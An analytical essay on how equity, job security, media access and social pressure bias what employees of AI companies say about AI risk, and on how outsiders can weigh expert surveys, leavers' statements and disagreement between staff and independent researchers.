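Disclosure is still useful, because readers can't allow for an interest that nobody has mentioned. But a form about payments leaves out the colleagues who left, the questions that nobody funded and the conclusions that an expert would find painful. Readers also can't tell from the form how much difference the payment made. To work that out, Barnes and Bero needed 75 reviews of the same question by people without the tie.

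## The incentives on staff of AI companies

An employee of an AI company would list her salary and perhaps some shares on a disclosure form. If she spoke in public, she could also lose permission to give interviews, influence over the company's decisions, her colleagues' good opinion and a later job elsewhere. Journalists have documented some of these incentives from company documents. The main evidence for others is employees' forum posts, and the effect on later jobs is mostly guesswork.

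### Shares, and the threat to take them away

AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's property, in stages over several years. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June 2026, so a stake of one hundred-thousandth of the company was worth about $9.7 million.

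In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which indefinitely barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, believing he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

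Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and that he had signed. He may not have read every clause, so his signature doesn't settle what he knew. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had made a matching promise to them.

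OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. Someone excluded from these sales could own millions of dollars in shares and be unable to spend any of it. That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI to remove any other terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns publicly, such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address tender offers. One critic thought OpenAI would probably never exclude anyone, because doing so would look so bad after Altman's promise, but that its vague answer gave former employees a little more to fear.

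The threat and its withdrawal are therefore well documented. It is unknown how many people kept quiet because of it.

Speaking up could lower the value of an employee's shares or lead the company to restrict her access to them, and these two risks can differ greatly in size. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares and expects a law slowing AI development to cut their value by 30 per cent, or $1.5 million. If her public support raises the chance of such a law by 1 in 10,000, speaking up costs her $150 on average. But if speaking up carries a 1 per cent chance that the company will take the shares or stop her selling them, it costs her $50,000 on average.

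Ordinary share ownership therefore gives most employees little financial reason to hide an opinion about a law, but it gives them a reason to hope that the law is unnecessary, and that hope can lead them to believe it. Share ownership matters much more for people whose judgement decides an outcome. If a safety evaluator with the same shares writes a report that delays a product and lowers the share price by 5 per cent, the report costs her $250,000.

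### Whether safety staff should own shares

A researcher left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, and he published his reasons. A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. The reader thought that people who judge whether a model is safe should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they decide it isn't.

The researcher agreed that the conflict was real and said it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. But he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for his own security and freedom. He also noted that refusing equity would not remove every financial bias, since an employee may keep quiet to protect a cash salary. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role changed.

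Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, said in the discussion that when he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money, he doesn't notice his shares affecting him at all. Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect this. He said many other things biased him, such as his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being among the first to know things. He thought his shares contributed only a tiny fraction of his bias.

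Thomas may be right about himself, but his testimony is weak evidence. The forensic experts who thought other kinds of people were most vulnerable to bias would probably have said something similar about themselves.

Some employees plan to donate much of their equity. Thomas has made a binding pledge to give half of his to charity. He reports that Anthropic matches such donations three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. If the company matches the gift in shares, charities would receive $20 million. If the share price then halved, the employee would lose $2.5 million and the charities $10 million. The pledge makes her less selfish, but she still has a reason to want the share price to stay high, and that reason may be stronger than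 before if she cares deeply about the charities.

Companies could replace safety staff's equity with cash of the same value. This would remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares. If safety staff refused equity and got nothing in its place, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some good researchers might choose the better-paid work.

The best policy also depends on the audience. One participant thought safety staff who speak to the public should have no visible conflict of interest, because outsiders struggle to tell what would benefit the company. Inside the company, though, someone who owns shares can tell colleagues that the safer choice will cost her money too.

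### Jobs and influence

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that people there don't really get fired for caring about the risk of human extinction. He was replying to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on how AI companies can act against the wishes of their staff. The one arguable case he knew of was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 in circumstances Gao called complicated. Aschenbrenner says he had upset managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised were not the reason for his departure, and accused him of leaking information.

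According to Gao, worried employees far more often leave because they feel sidelined or unhappy. He also described a gentler pressure on those who stay. Research on keeping AI under control gets a large boost if its supporters can argue that it will make models more capable or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. An employee can therefore speak freely about long-term risk yet not be given the staff or computing power to study it.

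Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, worries more about losing influence than about losing his job. In September 2025, he replied to *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, which called for public statements. He thought that if he publicly called for a ban, either nobody would notice, or colleagues would notice and be annoyed at the trouble for the company. Senior managers might then see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and listen to them less. When someone asked how likely this was, he said it had surely happened to some extent already.

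Nanda also disagrees with the proposal. He thinks a ban is unlikely to become law and that governments would probably implement it badly. He reasonably asked readers to remember that people who stay quiet may simply disagree. But it is hard for outsiders to tell disagreement from a wish to keep influence, because someone who values influence inside a company also has a reason to conclude that outside campaigns won't work.

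An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in the discussion that a global moratorium of several decades would be a substantial improvement on the present situation. The employee regularly says such things inside the company with few social consequences, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere. Gao wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad. A participant who opposes a pause supported Gao's right to say so, and thought it important for OpenAI to have a culture in which employees feel free to speak.

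These statements show that at least some employees can criticise the race on a public forum. They are weaker evidence about the average employee, because people who expected trouble would not have commented, and those who had already suffered for speaking out may have left.

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind described feeling a vague fear of talking publicly, especially at OpenAI. Looking back, he often couldn't name a specific consequence he had reason to fear. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of doing something that might get him fired. Pressure can therefore keep people quiet even if the company has never punished anyone, so the absence of punishments doesn't show that staff feel free to speak.

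### Permission to speak to the media

Nanda guesses that large companies let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to say something that could become a damaging headline. An employee who causes a problem loses permission to do more interviews. He describes this as a repeated game, in which people cooperate because they want to keep playing. Communications staff also often insist on the right to edit podcasts, and hosts agree because they hope to interview other employees later.

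Suppose a researcher expects to give 20 more interviews, and a frank remark has a 30 per cent chance of ending them. She would lose six interviews on average, so she will make the remark only if she thinks it is worth more than that. If she plans to resign next month, she has almost nothing to lose. A researcher may therefore sound much more critical when she leaves, even if her opinion has not changed.

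An employee can lose permission to speak publicly without losing their job. Nanda thought a company might fire someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things, but would probably only warn them for a single lapse. He considers a provocative social media post much less serious than an unauthorised interview. His account is an informed opinion about large companies in general and does not establish what Google's rules are.

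Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing for a global halt to the AI race, objected that the public hears a lot of cheerful talk about safety research and little about the horror researchers should feel. He thought that if a researcher could lose permission for mentioning that the world would be better off stopping, she should consider working somewhere else. Nanda replied that one department's caution about publicity is weak evidence of how the rest of a large company makes decisions.

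The two agreed on more than this suggests. Nanda said audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. He conceded that viewers of his own podcast interview might draw some wrong conclusions if they assumed he was fully speaking his. But he tries to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. If other employees do the same, an outsider can still learn from what they say in interviews, but should infer almost nothing from what they leave out.

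### Control over research papers

Companies can also influence what their researchers publish. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, such as software that recognises faces or sorts people by race or political affiliation, and that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing them. Reuters also found at least three cases in which Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to take great care to "strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide from the real challenges.

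Earlier that month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had lost her job after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She said the company fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work, including work on reducing the harms it described. He also said Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process.

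The Google cases concern present harms such as bias, and a company might treat papers on extinction differently. A similar dispute arose at OpenAI over research on the economic harm AI might do. In December 2025, Wired reported that four people familiar with the matter said the company had become more reluctant to publish such research. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, had written to colleagues that his team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

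Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it also has to build solutions and take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research team and that the team does rigorous work.

The reports about Google rest partly on written policies and messages, so the control is well established. It is harder to know how many findings it changed. Some reviews probably correct real mistakes, as with the central banks whose managers review papers. But if a company publishes ten papers on the benefits of AI and none on its harms, a reader can't tell whether its researchers found no harms or its managers held back the papers that reported them.

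### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids the companies that build these models to punish certain employees for reporting dangers. The protection is narrow in several ways:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents.
- It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the authority to act.
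- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In broad terms, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The law also requires larger developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

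SB 53 protects disclosures but not opinions. If a safety engineer tells the attorney general that her company concealed a dangerous test result, the company may not retaliate. If she tells a newspaper that nobody should build superintelligence, the law does not protect her. The free speech clause of the US constitution does not protect her either, because it restrains the government and not private employers.

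California's labour code bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. This might protect someone who campaigns for a law to slow AI development, but it is less clear whether it would protect a researcher who publicly criticised her employer's product. The European Union's whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The directive protects people who report that a company has broken rules, so it doesn't help someone whose complaint is that the rules are too weak.

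Even a broader law would leave much of the pressure in place. A court can order a company to pay damages to someone it fired, but it can't easily make managers invite her to meetings or trust her with an interview.

### Colleagues and later jobs

Thomas lists his social environment among his biases. Another participant in the equity discussion recalled an argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing distorts a person's judgement more than owning shares does. This is plausible, but the evidence is almost entirely testimony. Global News reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His words could refer to pressure from colleagues, managers or customers.

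Colleagues can discourage a researcher from saying that AI is dangerous, or from saying that it isn't. For example, on a team where everyone expects disaster, a researcher who thinks the danger is small may keep quiet.

There is even less evidence about how criticising an AI company affects later jobs. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that the company had come to prioritise products over safety, and Anthropic hired him within weeks. This is only one case, but it shows that such criticism need not end a career in the industry.

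Leike, however, criticized only one company, so its rivals had no reason to mind. Almost every employer that needs an AI researcher's skills would dislike a proposal to slow down every company. If this discourages people from supporting such a proposal, the whole field would be under the same pressure, and in the earlier model, shared pressure made unanimous dismissals almost worthless as evidence. There is no documented case of an AI company refusing to hire someone for supporting a slowdown, so this incentive remains conjecture.

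### How responsible employees can make up an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that AI companies could take terrible risks even if their employees are decent and intelligent, contrary to what outsiders sometimes assume. The essay imagines a company that must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the risk, because the end of the world is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy. The essay then describes how a company could make this choice even if every employee would prefer to lose the market share.

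Hiring is one way that a company's staff can come to underestimate a risk. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and 200 each put the chance that a project will end in catastrophe at 2, 5, 10, 13 and 20 per cent. Their average estimate is 10 per cent, which is correct. If the company hires only the 400 who put the risk at 5 per cent or less, its employees' sincere estimates will average 3.5 per cent.

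An AI company can end up with staff who dismiss the risk of extinction without anyone planning it. Gao thought selective hiring was very real at OpenAI, partly because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and many who do join leave under stress. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk seriously. He also thought that most people, at any company, have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading.

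Staff also face a collective action problem, in which each person acts sensibly but the group gets a result nobody wants. Suppose a launch needs 100 engineers, and all of them oppose it. If one refuses to work on it, the company replaces him and launches anyway, so he loses his job for nothing. If all 100 refused, the launch would stop. But each has to decide without knowing what the others will do, so they all comply.

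The essay concedes that a single refusal has some effect, because the company loses time and skill when it replaces people, and it advises employees not to go along with things they oppose. It also suggests that a company could keep teams apart so that nobody sees the whole danger. Gao doubts that this matters much at OpenAI. He said the company had not often kept work secret between teams, and that where it had, the secrecy probably changed few people's minds about the risk of extinction.

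Employees may also think that continuing is right. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, attributes the companies' decision to continue to commercial incentives and to the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Fortune (2026) describes the same belief, that a careful company has to win because no rival will behave as well. People at several companies believe this about their own employer, but at most one of those companies can be the most responsible.

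### When talk of danger pays

So far the incentives have mostly discouraged talk of danger, but such talk can also be good publicity. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would benefit them as the dominant companies. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, days after filing to go public, suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".

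If rules require safety tests that cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that sound strict.

Warnings can also lead into advertising. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's unprecedented risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes these remarks.

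The marketing theory fits "AI is extremely powerful, and we are the careful ones" very well but fits "nobody should build this, including us" badly, because a halt would remove the products that the warning is supposed to help sell. Anthropic's suggestion of a slowdown falls somewhere in between. The company made it conditional on agreement from its global peers and on some means of enforcement, so it had little to lose unless others accepted.

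The marketing theory explains companies' statements better than those of individual employees. Curi and colleagues spent months talking to dozens of insiders, who sounded increasingly frightened, and thought it reckless not to take them seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon's claim that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI companies are generally more worried. The marketing theory could explain this, since senior employees tend to own more shares, but so could their better knowledge of unreleased models. Coxon gave up his shares, as Fortune (2026) noted in a commentary on his resignation, so he had no stake in a higher share price.

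### Critics' funders and audiences

People who campaign against AI companies have incentives of their own. An organisation founded to stop the AI race would lose its purpose, and probably its donors, if its staff concluded that the race was safe. Writers can attract readers with alarming claims, or with books that dismiss the alarm as a fraud. A critic who becomes known for one view may lose as much by changing her mind as an employee would.

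People who work on AI safety outside the companies face mixed incentives from their funders. Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this work, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, has also invested in Anthropic. In a discussion of charitable giving, Nanda estimated that Anthropic's founders and employees represent tens of billions of dollars, and expected this to bring nonprofits much more funding. If some of those nonprofits study or criticise AI companies, their staff could have reason to warn loudly about AI in general while treating Anthropic gently.

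There is little direct evidence of how much any of this affects what critics say. The known sums are usually much larger on the companies' side, but someone with no other income can depend on a small salary as much as on a large one.

### Which ideas staff have reason to dismiss

The incentives differ so much between ideas that an outsider should not discount everything an employee says about AI by the same amount. The table gives the likely direction of bias for several claims. These are judgements based on the incentives above, and nobody has measured them.

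| Claim | Staff have reason to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "My employer should stop, whatever its rivals do" | Dismiss it | It threatens the speaker's shares, job and influence together |
| "Governments should ban the most advanced AI" | Dismiss it | It would hurt nearly every employer in the industry |
| "Current methods will soon stop improving" | Dismiss it | It lowers the value of the company and of the speaker's skills |
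| "Safety work inside AI companies does a lot of good" | Endorse it | It justifies the jobs of safety staff |
| "If we stopped, someone worse would win" | Endorse it | It justifies carrying on |
| "AI could kill everyone" | No clear direction | It advertises power, but also invites restrictions and frightens customers |
| "The law should require safety tests" | No clear direction | Tests cost money, but may burden smaller rivals more |
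| "All companies should slow down together" | No clear direction by late 2026 | It would reduce revenue, but some employers had begun to say it themselves |

The direction of these incentives can change with the employer and the date. In September 2025, Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies publicly asked for all AI companies to be shut down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees made a weaker request, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), people inside OpenAI were debating how far and how fast the race could safely go.

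An employee who supports a coordinated slowdown after her chief executive has done so risks much less than one who supported it in 2023. If she dismisses the idea instead, her dismissal is more informative than it would have been then, because she could have endorsed it with little risk. She would still be taking a risk if she said that her own company should stop first.

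## Comparing experts who face different incentives

The patient whose surgeon dismissed the new pill has several ways to find out what surgeons really think of it. She can ask a retired surgeon, or surgeons on a fixed salary, who earn the same whichever treatment she chooses. She can look for an anonymous poll, or for surgeons who recommend the pill even though they lose income by it. She can also ask her own surgeon for reasons and look up the trials.

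An outsider to AI research can use the same five methods. Each corrects for some effects of an incentive but not for others.

| Method | Best at correcting | Misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare groups with different incentives | Motivated belief | Incentives that both groups share | The groups may differ in what they know or in who joined them |
| Survey experts anonymously | Hiding an opinion | Motivated belief | A small change in wording can move the answers a long way |
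| Ask people who have left | Hiding an opinion | Questions that nobody at the company examined | Discontented leavers speak up more than contented ones |
| Look for statements against interest | Hiding an opinion | Selection, since a company that hires only sceptics will produce no such statements | The speaker may gain something that outsiders don't see |
| Check the reasons | Motivated belief | Questions that the expert never examined | The expert may give only the reasons on one side |

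### When staff and outsiders agree or differ

Suppose someone asks 200 employees of AI companies and 200 independent researchers with similar knowledge whether a proposal deserves a serious trial. If 40 per cent of each group say yes, incentives probably explain little of what the employees think, since people without the incentive said yes at the same rate.

Agreement between the employees and the independent experts counts for most when the independents have no financial tie to the companies and formed their opinions separately. The independents may hope for jobs or grants from the same companies, or they may have picked up their opinions from the employees. The employees could also agree with the independents despite being biased by their pay, if what they know makes them like the proposal and what they earn makes them dislike it.

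Now suppose 20 per cent of employees say yes, compared with 50 per cent of independents. Three explanations fit:

- **Bias:** working for the company changed what people believe or are willing to say.
- **Selection:** people who liked the proposal never applied, failed to get a job or have left.
- **Inside information:** employees have seen evidence that independents haven't, such as an unpublished trial that failed.

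An outsider should lean towards the independents if bias explains why the two groups disagree, and towards the employees if inside information does. If selection explains it, neither group is a fair sample of the profession, because some of the independents refused to work where the employees do. Two further pieces of evidence would help to tell these explanations apart.

| | Bias | Selection | Inside information |
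|---|---|---|---|
| What employees thought before they joined | Much what independents think | Much what they think now | Much what independents think |
| What happens if the company publishes its evidence | Little changes | Little changes | Independents move towards the employees |

Employees' opinions from before they joined a company can show whether they already held their current views. If they changed their minds after joining, the cause could be either bias or inside information. Outsiders can distinguish the two if the company publishes its evidence. If the company needs to keep the evidence secret, it could show it to a few independent experts, who would report only whether it had changed their minds.

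A control question helps to measure the incentive's effect. Suppose the two groups differ by only 10 points on a technical question where neither has money at stake. If selection and inside information affect both questions equally, they explain 10 of the 30 points on the proposal. Without the incentive, about 40 per cent of employees would have said yes instead of 20, so pressure led half of the would-be supporters to say no, and q is about 0.5. Attributing the whole gap to pressure would have put q at 0.6.

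*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found a gap between experts who face different incentives. It reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked about controversies in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among respondents at universities, 82 per cent agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58 per cent of those in industry.

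All three explanations are possible. Firms pay industry researchers, people who distrust firms may prefer to work at universities, and industry researchers can see for themselves how firms choose what to study. Academics have a stake too, because they compete with firms for staff and attention. The survey can't show which explanation is right. But most industry respondents agreed with a criticism of their own sector that they had some reason to reject, and their agreement is more persuasive than the higher rate of agreement among academics.

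### What surveys show about AI experts by employer

Surveys on the dangers of AI have reached far more people, but their main results reveal little about employers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016, with 352 respondents that year, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024.

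Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On average, the remaining respondents gave an 18 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 per cent.

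Portfolio reports these figures only for the sample as a whole. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable models, are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. If these researchers made up 5 per cent of the sample and all of them put the risk below 10 per cent, then 51 per cent of the whole sample would put it at 10 per cent or more, compared with 54 per cent of everyone else. Nobody could tell from the total that the companies' staff disagreed. Reporting universities and industry separately might not help either, since "industry" can include a bank's data scientists as well as OpenAI's.

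With a response rate this low, the people who replied may be unusually worried. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. A commenter in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the results, listed academia and industry among the groups that differed most, but thought it implausible that views on risk had doubled anyone's response rate, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI. Even if researchers who gave at least 10 per cent had been twice as likely as others to reply to the fourth survey, their true share would be about 34 per cent.

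Grace has argued publicly for considering a slowdown, so a sceptic might suspect that her survey questions lead people towards alarming answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four wordings of the question about outcomes like extinction produced similar answers in 2023. Forecasts of dates are much less stable. In the fourth survey, researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance of automating every occupation by 2098. These two milestones are nearly the same, yet the answers differ by 56 years, which is more than most incentives could shift them.

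The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes them as highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier companies. The institute sought out prominent people whom policymakers would likely consult, so the panel is not a random sample.

In 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* grouped company engineers with economists in a single expert median, but reported separate medians for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. One question asked when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If having a stake in AI made people exaggerate its pace, the experts should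 have expected this sooner than the superforecasters. But economists and policy specialists may have pulled the experts' median later, so this is weak evidence about company staff.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The study had 272 participants, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. The team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of the people who received them (20 per cent) completed the survey. The study's table of employers lists 102 people at universities and nine at frontier AI companies.

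The panel thought developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, bore the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. Staff of those developers have an obvious reason to disagree. Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymity and aggregation limit the influence of individual interests, but because the study reports only aggregate results, readers can't see whether answers differed by employer. Nine people would be too few to measure such a difference anyway. If three of them held some view, the true share among similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 70 per cent.

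Saeri and colleagues also admit that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. General surveys may have the opposite problem, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that they may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

A survey designed to detect the incentive's effect would include questions about what to do about AI as well as how dangerous it is, because company staff have a clearer reason to oppose a halt than to deny the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a survey in which Field asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible, and split the answers by career. Asking several hundred frontier company staff and as many independent experts the same question would test the incentive's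 effect much more directly.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Outsiders often rely on one expert's account of what other experts think. The NLP Community Metasurvey tested how accurate such accounts are by asking researchers to predict their colleagues' answers. Its target group was people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5 per cent, responded.

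The surveyed researchers misjudged their colleagues' opinions most on scaling, which means giving existing methods more data and computing power. On average, they predicted that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. The survey measured only how well researchers knew one another's opinions, so that minority may have been closer to the truth than the majority.

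Researchers also underestimated how critical their colleagues were of the field. Two thirds agreed that most published work in it was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had predicted. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less likely to speak in public, or that people wrongly see those who do as unrepresentative. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

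The sample may explain part of the mismatch, as 37 per cent of respondents had found the survey through Twitter. Researchers did better on some topics, including artificial general intelligence, where they knew that the field was divided. Still, an error of 30 points gives a newcomer good reason to treat a senior researcher's claim that nobody serious believes something as one person's opinion and not as a survey of the field.

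It may be just as hard for outsiders to tell what people who study AI safety think. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with experts in 2023 and 2024, found the field more divided than an outsider might infer. Many opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Everyone interviewed already took the risk of catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so a broader group would probably have disagreed even more.

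### People who have left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and he added that the company had acted very responsibly. His job had evidently discouraged him from speaking, but he had not been hiding this fear for years. A comment on *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions an interview in which he explained that he changed his mind while working on a learning method inspired by the brain. He realised that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, would outperform any such method.

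Daniel Kokotajlo had written about the dangers of advanced AI before he joined OpenAI, and he left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He expected to lose his equity by refusing its exit agreement, so criticizing the company went against his financial interest. This is strong evidence that he meant what he said but weaker evidence that he was right, because people can make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

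Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI did not fully grasp the stakes, while those at Anthropic did but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also said that executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, those executives are hiding their opinions, and outsiders could learn this only from someone who had heard both versions, though they can't check that person's account.

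People who leave a company and publicly explain why are a self-selected sample of its staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 think it is reckless. In one year, 20 of those 100 leave, along with 45 of the other 900. Five of the 20 worried leavers publicly explain why they left, as does one of the other 45. An outsider who counts only public statements would conclude that five in six leavers think the company is reckless, when 31 per cent of all leavers and 10 per cent of the original staff think so.

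The people who stay also become less representative. If the same rates continued for five years and the company hired nobody, the share of worried employees would fall from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent even if nobody changed their mind. Public statements by those who left would exaggerate how worried the staff were, and a survey of those who remained would understate how many employees had ever been worried.

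In this example, 59 people left without saying anything. Some may have been happy there and found a better job, while others may have kept quiet because they feared a lawsuit. To find out why they left and said nothing, someone could list everyone who left a team in a given year and ask them all the same questions in confidence. Staying is no easier to interpret. An employee may stay because she disagrees with the critics, needs the salary or thinks she can do more good inside.

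Experts who leave also face new incentives. Someone who has given up a fortune has a motive to believe the sacrifice was worth it, and someone who joins a campaign group or a rival company has a new employer to please. Hinton, who had retired, probably had less to gain from his warning than most experts who leave.

The public estimates in September 2026 allow a very small comparison between people who stayed and people who left. Most come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which reports Marcus Williams's figure secondhand. Hinton's comes from International Business Times.

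| Person | Position | Chance of human extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade |
| Marcus Williams | Works at OpenAI | 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google | 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50%, with no time limit given |

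There is no sign here that current staff give lower estimates than former staff. But these are only four people who chose to speak, and their estimates cover different periods and conditions. The estimates also concern the danger of AI in general, not whether the speaker's own employer should stop.

### Warning of danger while still building it

Some people think that experts such as Hubinger can't believe their own warnings, or they would stop building AI. The usual reply is that one person's resignation may change very little. Suppose an engineer cares only about how her choice affects the outcome. She should resign if:

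d × V > S

where d is how much her resignation would reduce the probability of catastrophe, V is how much she values avoiding one, and S is what she would lose by leaving. The probability of catastrophe itself does not appear. If the company would soon replace her and d is one in a million, she will stay unless avoiding catastrophe is worth more than a million times as much to her as the job. This is true whether she thinks the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If she works on safety, she may even think that leaving would increase the risk.

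The reply is less convincing for a chief executive, who can change what a whole company does. If closing the company would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one in a thousand, closing it makes sense for her even if she values avoiding catastrophe just a thousand times as much as what she would lose. She may still expect a less careful rival to take over the work, but that belief suits her, so an outsider should want evidence for it.

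A resignation can also matter more than the loss of one engineer. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that prominent researchers backed Coxon after he left Anthropic. Among them was Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, who said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Coxon's departure probably had more effect through this publicity than by slowing Anthropic's work, though the hundredth such resignation might attract much less attention.

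Staying is therefore only weak evidence that an employee's warning is insincere. Suppose 60 per cent of employees who believe such a warning would stay, compared with 95 per cent of those who don't. An outsider who was 70 per cent sure that an employee was sincere should lower that to about 60 per cent after learning that she stayed.

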